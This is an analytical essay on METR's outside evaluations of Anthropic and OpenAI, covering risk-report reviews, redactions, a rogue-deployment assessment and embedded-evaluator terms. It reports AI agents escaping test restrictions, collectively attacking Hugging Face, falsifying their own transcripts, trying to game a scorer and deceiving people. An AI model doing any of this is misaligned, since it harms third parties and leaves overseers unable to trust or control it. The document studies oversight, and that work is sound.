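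METR's next review, published on 8 May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of the company's junior researchers, and that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey was too weak to serve as the main evidence.

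The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the chance was very low.

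Five of the 16 did not tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Following up only on the worrying answers could only make the result more reassuring. If one of the other 11 had misread the question and given too reassuring an answer, nobody would have found out.

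One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a no. METR said this made the published result inaccurate.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a stricter tier of its safety policy, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work.

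A larger problem was that Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to consider the risk low. METR replied that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only decided what to investigate, progress could still become dangerously fast. Even a perfect survey about replacing junior researchers might not have detected such a speed-up.

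METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish" it. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report to go on. It was persuaded by evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also sent METR some further information that pointed towards low risk, but METR did not consider it enough without the outside evidence.

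METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of its review on 14 April. It expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey's result, so it wrote a second version of the review that took the correction into account. METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from the second version but kept its verdict. It published both versions and recommended the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first published it.

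Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it did not do so and removed nothing. It had let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block publication.

This is the clearest evidence in METR's work with Anthropic that a participant can publish an unfavourable finding. The criticism of the survey is hard to dismiss because anyone can follow it without trusting METR. But publication did Anthropic fairly little harm, because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months, METR was criticising the argument and not the rating, and neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. METR has not concluded in any of its reviews that a model was too dangerous to use, so what would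 happen if it did is still untested.

### Anthropic's faster research

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it ran to 186 pages and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the company's management, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so when the blogger thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review requested by the trust would have been slightly more independent of management.

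METR's October review of the misalignment section was lighter than its first review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic still had a veto, although METR had said five months earlier that it wanted to move away from vetoes. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new ones for independent evaluators. Anthropic again removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summed up those conclusions as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

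In mid-August, METR had begun a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It ran until late October and produced a review of the August report's section on automated research and METR's own assessment, both published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR its private version of the risk report, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. The investigation was separate from the work of the team METR later embedded at the company.

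METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) The estimate relied heavily on scores from internal models that the public had never seen. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed.

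The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but said the gain was below the threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

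METR said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could tell how close Anthropic's own estimate was to the threshold because it had both versions of the report. Someone who read only the public version could not have known this.

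Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions about risk but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this in its opening redaction statement, a short notice of whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

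Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious reason, but outsiders can't easily assess it because they would need to see the removed information to judge whether Anthropic removed too much. METR had seen that information, but found some of the redactions difficult to describe without revealing their contents.

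Anyone could check METR's reasoning about the survey in May, but in November readers largely had to trust its judgement about evidence they could not see. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

It is unclear how unwelcome the November findings were to Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be glad to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast. METR was also able to publish the less flattering finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

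### The Frontier Risk Report

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR chose the question and built its own case rather than reviewing someone else's argument.

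METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the sequence:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about what they could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose.
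4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, but had no right to approve the text.

Companies could therefore keep facts out of the public report but could not edit METR's conclusions. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

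METR concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from a company that actively investigated, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

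The conclusion rested partly on METR's own tests and partly on what the companies told it. METR judged the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure (*Progress Report*, 2026). The agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert weeks, but were noticeably worse at stealth and strategic judgement. It would have been fairly difficult for a company to distort these test results, unless it had given METR a weaker model than the one it was using.

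METR depended more on the companies when it assessed agents' motives. It collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, drawing on its own tests, public documents and private reports from companies. Agents often did this to finish a hard task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That is reassuring only if the companies would have noticed such a case and told METR about it.

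METR's assessment of opportunity also depended on company information. METR thought that monitoring an agent's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies had given it technical details showing that their best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR ran its own experiments on misleading reasoning, but one of its researchers had tested the monitoring from inside only at Anthropic. For the other three companies, it relied much more on their own descriptions of their systems.

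### What readers of the Frontier Risk Report could not see

In the report's redaction statement, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed no information that was important to its conclusions. This assurance has value because METR had seen the removed material and staked its reputation on the claim. But METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective, and the report does not note the removal of several details that supported its main claims. The statement also does not cover information that a company never gave METR.

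METR also held back some things itself. It said in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to a removal and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR gave this as an example of how its relationships had influenced the work, though a careful evaluator might leave out such a claim about anybody. Readers cannot tell whether METR would have dropped an equally shaky claim that made a company look good.

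METR could thus publish an unwelcome conclusion about the industry without asking permission, but it was much less free to criticise one company. For example, it found that the quality of real monitoring systems varied. The public might reasonably want to know which company's was worst, but METR had designed the report to avoid such comparisons.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also withdraw for any reason without METR announcing it. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn. METR offered this option to get companies to join a process that nobody had tried before, and it may have been necessary. The four companies that METR names all stayed to the end, but readers would not know if a fifth had dropped out.

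## The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two months after METR published its Frontier Risk Report, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and coordinated through an improvised message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and found out only on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

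On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on a much smaller investigation, separate from the review of OpenAI's monitoring system that was already under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to METR. METR published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

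### Six days over three visits

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions or worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour.

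OpenAI chose the dates because agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But the outside investigators' scope therefore excluded important events. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message-board entry on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. For these events, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, along with its statement that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate its understanding.

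The original plan was for two days on site. When the investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full board of 1.2 million entries. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

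On 3 August the evaluators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be more confident that they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that reconstructing the data would take substantial extra time, and invited the evaluators back to ask questions about the data they already had.

During this second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found the writers of only three. Most of the relevant activity was evidently missing, and they said so in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, told them on 12 August that the transcripts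 covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to see a fuller set.

The investigators received that set during the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. It contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, but it chose this set with one simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and there was only one message they could not connect to any agent. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

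The later transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which became one of the report's three main findings. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. If the investigation had ended after two days, the published report would probably have omitted it.

There is no sign that OpenAI withheld the transcripts to hide something. Its own investigation was still going on, and it confirmed the gap with its own staff's work rather than disputing it. But OpenAI had been willing to let the investigators publish without the fuller set, and offered that set only after they had shown how much they were missing.

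METR took no payment, in line with its policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also let the investigators process up to ten times as much text per minute as before.

### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, though it ran only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

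METR disclosed several problems with the AI analysts' work. One analyst missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by using stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The investigators had a second AI analyst check the first one's work, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

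The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt later wrote on X, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the AI analysts' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

METR argued that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. That is surely right, but with several more weeks, the investigators could have checked far more of Sol's work by hand. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk of Sol covering for copies of itself, though OpenAI might well have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

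### What they found and how sure they were

The investigators were most confident about the scale of the collaboration. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The message count comes from the board itself, but the figure of 700 depends on Sol's classification of the transcripts. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model and the rest were Sol, though METR could not rule out that a few came from other models.

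The investigators were less sure about the agents' motive. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Early reports had said the agents broke in to steal the answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI analyst judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

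OpenAI put more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, which it called "a primary driver" of the incident, although it also described their preoccupation with the scorer. The difference matters because someone who thinks the agents were looking for answers might try to hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. Some expressed ethical doubts in their reasoning, but these very rarely changed what they did. This finding came partly from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. A search of the whole set found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

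In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler falsification, which would be hard to detect if successful. It found no case up to 13 July of an agent altering earlier parts of its record, but it did not have the transcripts from the following week, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

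The searches also turned up only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by humans, as opposed to automated checks. This is one of the more reassuring results, but probably also one of the least reliable, because METR relied on Sol to find such examples and was not confident that it would have caught stronger ones.

METR's answer to OpenAI's added question was that it thought the test had contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended route, and METR thought agents given impossible tasks had searched widely for ways to cheat. This is a plausible part of the explanation, but the investigators could not compare it with the effects of training, which they had no mandate to study.

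### What OpenAI removed and what the authors changed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Paraphrasing loses information because the agents wrote in a compressed style that the investigators sometimes struggled to interpret. They left out one extract, about whether an agent expected its deception of the scorer to work, because it was not among the 30 and they were not confident enough in their interpretation to paraphrase it.

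OpenAI also removed technical details of its test environment and various quantities, such as how much computing some agents had left. The most significant removal was probably some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The first of the seven questions was whether the models were in internal use or only for testing, so this removal left part of the answer incomplete. OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

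OpenAI gave feedback on the report four times between 2 and 24 August. Besides making redactions and correcting errors, the authors changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They did not list these changes, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's comments made passages clearer or less alarming. METR could have shown at least some of the changes. In May, it published two versions of its review criticising Anthropic's staff survey and explained how they differed.

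The authors wrote that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

### Writing with the next invitation in mind

As in the Frontier Risk Report, METR admitted in a footnote that its relationships with companies had influenced its work. This time it added that it wanted to avoid discouraging them from sharing information about incidents. The investigators were aware that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future serious incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

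METR was now reporting on one company, whose agents had already harmed someone else, whereas the earlier report had covered four companies and a risk that was still mostly in the future.

There is a good case that the restraint was prudent. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily while it was still working out what had happened, and other developers could see how it was treated. If a company that invites investigators comes out looking much worse than one that keeps quiet, the next company will probably keep quiet. Patience also helped the investigators get more transcripts, from 80 at the start to about 1,300 by the end. They still reported publicly that hundreds of agents joined a crime, that some falsified their records, and that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity.

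The case for calling this self-censorship is that the authors stood by the claims they made, but readers also need to know about claims they softened or chose not to press. Emphasis matters a great deal in a 91-page report because most people will read a summary or a news story. METR praised the exercise in the main text as "an excellent precedent" and put the admission in a footnote. Forlini's article quoted similar praise from METR's thread on X and did not mention the footnote.

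The pressure on evaluators is also likely to be strongest after the worst incidents, when candour matters most, because those incidents give a developer more reason to regret inviting outsiders. Evaluators could feel this pressure without any threat from OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

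How much this matters depends on what the report would otherwise have said, which only its authors and perhaps OpenAI know. The public lost nothing if the authors chose a neutral word over an angry one, but it did lose something if they moved an important finding to a less prominent place, even though every sentence was still true. METR deserves credit for disclosing the bias, because hardly anyone would otherwise have known to ask about it. But it didn't say where the bias was, so readers can only discount the whole report a little. A few examples of the judgement calls would have been much more useful.

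### Compared with METR's July proposal

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked developers in July to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to have independent researchers lead the investigation of the most serious ones, or at least review it in depth. The table compares the rest of the proposal with what the investigators got.

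| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| **Questions** | |
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions | Answered, with some context removed |
| Which safeguards were active | Partly answered; how well they worked was out of scope |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Answered |
| Whether agents deceived people | Answered with limited confidence |
| Whether copies of the models colluded | Answered in detail |
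| Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern | Out of scope |
| Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| How training produced the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Whether the developer's planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| **Access** | |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of message-board activity, on the third visit |
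| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data | None |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations to establish basic facts quickly, and the August work fits that description fairly well. It described in detail what the agents did and how they explained it to themselves, but could not establish why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way or whether OpenAI's response would prevent a repeat.

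OpenAI described the work more broadly, as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues involved in this incident". METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the report's claims was out of scope. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis, a much weaker claim than saying outsiders had checked it. OpenAI's broader description could easily lead readers to assume, wrongly, that outsiders had examined the causes.

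Some of the missing access would have been hard to provide. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the incident and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped to break into another company, but it also prevented anyone from testing how far the model would go in a similar situation.

OpenAI had already searched the training records. It reported that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, and that training had reinforced them. It found a similar rise in unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI published these unflattering findings voluntarily. But it evidently had the records in a form that AI monitors could search, so it could probably have let METR run its own searches if it had allowed more time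 and a wider scope.

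## The evaluators' conditions and METR's place inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, seventeen days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators much of the access that METR had lacked at OpenAI. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that the AI industry should slow down, and made this access the first step of his plan. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Each frontier company would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this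 step now". According to Reuters, Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones describes what he promised as "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

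The most important words in Amodei's commitment are probably "ongoing" and "training pipelines". A test before release lasts a week or two and covers one finished model. The August investigation at OpenAI covered a single incident and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. An evaluator inside the company all year could watch a training run go wrong and ask the people responsible about it that week.

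As worded, though, the commitment left open how many evaluators there would be, who would choose them, what the company could withhold and what would happen if the company and the evaluators fell out. Altman's promise to match it had the same gaps.

### Five conditions

Evaluators tried to fill some of these gaps on 18 September, when the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared as an open letter. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. They signed in a personal capacity, but several work for evaluators that might get these contracts, including METR and Transluce. They set out five conditions:

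1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or offer any reward that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. It should encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
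3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The company should limit its non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak promptly and without a filter to its board, and allow them to publish findings and evidence. It may redact for a limited time, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
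4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can be confident will continue.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, meaning the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. This includes systems, data, tools, physical spaces and candid one-on-one conversations. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

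None of the five conditions sets a point at which an evaluator should refuse work or leave. Almost all are demands on the companies, and the signatories did not promise to turn down an arrangement that fell short. A signatory could accept work that met only two of the conditions without breaking its word.

This weakens the letter as a bargaining tool. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can look for another that asks for less, and a shared minimum only prevents this if evaluators are prepared to act on it together. Getting 200 people to agree on such a minimum may have been impossible, particularly when some of them were about to negotiate with the companies. The letter is still useful for judging a deal once the deal is public.

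The forum called its list incomplete and wanted such conditions to become enforceable standards, giving AEF-1 as one example. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also doesn't stop a developer from using future access to influence the current evaluation. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and, halfway through the evaluation, offers him a job at four times his salary.

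In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) attacked the letter's first condition, arguing that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with the AI industry. The head of one member organisation, for instance, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties are a fair reason for disclosure, but a past job at OpenAI is weak evidence of leniency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, also used to work there and is one of the company's harsher critics. The worry about future access is much stronger, because METR has twice admitted that its relationships with companies affected what it wrote.

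### Checking claims or publishing evidence

The letter is more about the terms of evaluation than about what evaluators should do once they are inside. Two proposals that month differed considerably on the latter.

Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. She had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was writing for herself. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly check. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to take control, and a model with good scores on alignment tests may have learned to game them in training. If nobody knows yet which evidence matters, an evaluator's verdict is mostly a judgement call. Cotra therefore wanted the evidence to be public so that the field could argue about it and develop standards.

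Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days later, proposed that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims and publish the result. Apollo warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

Under Apollo's plan, the evaluator has a definite task, the developer knows which records it needs to open, and readers can see whether a claim held up. But as with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a developer can leave a danger out of its claims. Cotra's approach avoids that weakness but soon conflicts with trade secrecy, because the evidence she wants made public is often what a company least wants to share with competitors.

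### METR's October proposals

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. According to Reuters, it wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR's history explains each of these proposals. An employee is less likely to admit that a safety process failed if a manager is listening, and METR had managed only one interview in its first review of an Anthropic report. Publication needs to be timely because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release. METR's critical review of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 came out after customers had been using the model for three months. METR had already told readers about redactions in its Frontier Risk Report and its Hugging Face report. Three weeks after making the proposals, it had the right to disclose them in its November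 review of Anthropic's chapter on automated research.

Also in October, METR set out how outsiders might assess the alignment of a developer's unreleased models, particularly the worst that its AI agents could plausibly do. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

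This proposal goes well beyond employee-level access to documents. Evaluators usually test a model in situations they invent, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure the results are informative about other situations. With the developer's training code and simulation tools, evaluators could run experiments much closer to how the company builds and uses its models. OpenAI acknowledged in November that the assessment it had agreed on with METR would be less expansive than the proposal.

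METR published the proposals on staff interviews and redactions one day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. By then METR presumably knew what it would get from Anthropic, so it may have published them more to set out terms it hoped other developers would match than to negotiate with Anthropic.

### What the companies wanted in the negotiations

Reuters learned of the talks from anonymous sources, two of whom said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. On 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei had written "without editorial control", both companies still wanted strict editorial control.

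They also worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry proprietary information to its rivals. One source described two possible safeguards: the developer's employees could watch the embedded team work, or evaluators embedded at one developer could be required to stay out of the others during that time.

Neither safeguard is unreasonable, but both would hamper evaluation. An escort makes it hard for evaluators to talk privately with a nervous employee, and the company learns what interests them as soon as they open a file. A rule against working at two companies would shrink an already small pool of experts. It would also make it harder for evaluators to compare developers or carry good safety practices between them, and their ability to do this is one of the better arguments for having them.

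Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. This is only a partial denial, since Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve some evaluators' reports.

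OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But a company that can remove the important passages doesn't need to approve the full text, and Reuters had seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

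One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. It is unclear why Anthropic changed its position. The evaluators may have held out, or Anthropic may have noticed that the terms it was seeking looked bad beside its chief executive's essay. Reuters had not yet published its story, though it may already have been asking questions. The reason matters because this is one of the few publicly known cases in which a developer improved its terms during a negotiation.

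### The arrangement of 15 October

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

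Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it.

That exception could be important. For example, METR's confidence in monitoring agents' written reasoning depended partly on technical details from the companies. If a new design let a model reason at length without writing anything down, this monitoring would become much less reliable. An evaluator would need to know about the change but might not know enough to ask about it.

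METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval, CNA reported, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories the two agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks go too far, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. METR said that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

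The right to object makes excessive redaction embarrassing and lets readers know when to be suspicious, though it will not restore the redacted information. It also improves on the veto that Anthropic held over METR's reviews in May and October.

METR's embedded team also works under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation is an alternative to banning METR from working with other developers, and METR signed an agreement with OpenAI the following month. The drawback is that the team's six members have to reach conclusions without help from most of their colleagues.

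### Three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR was the only evaluator on the highest tier when UA.News published *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

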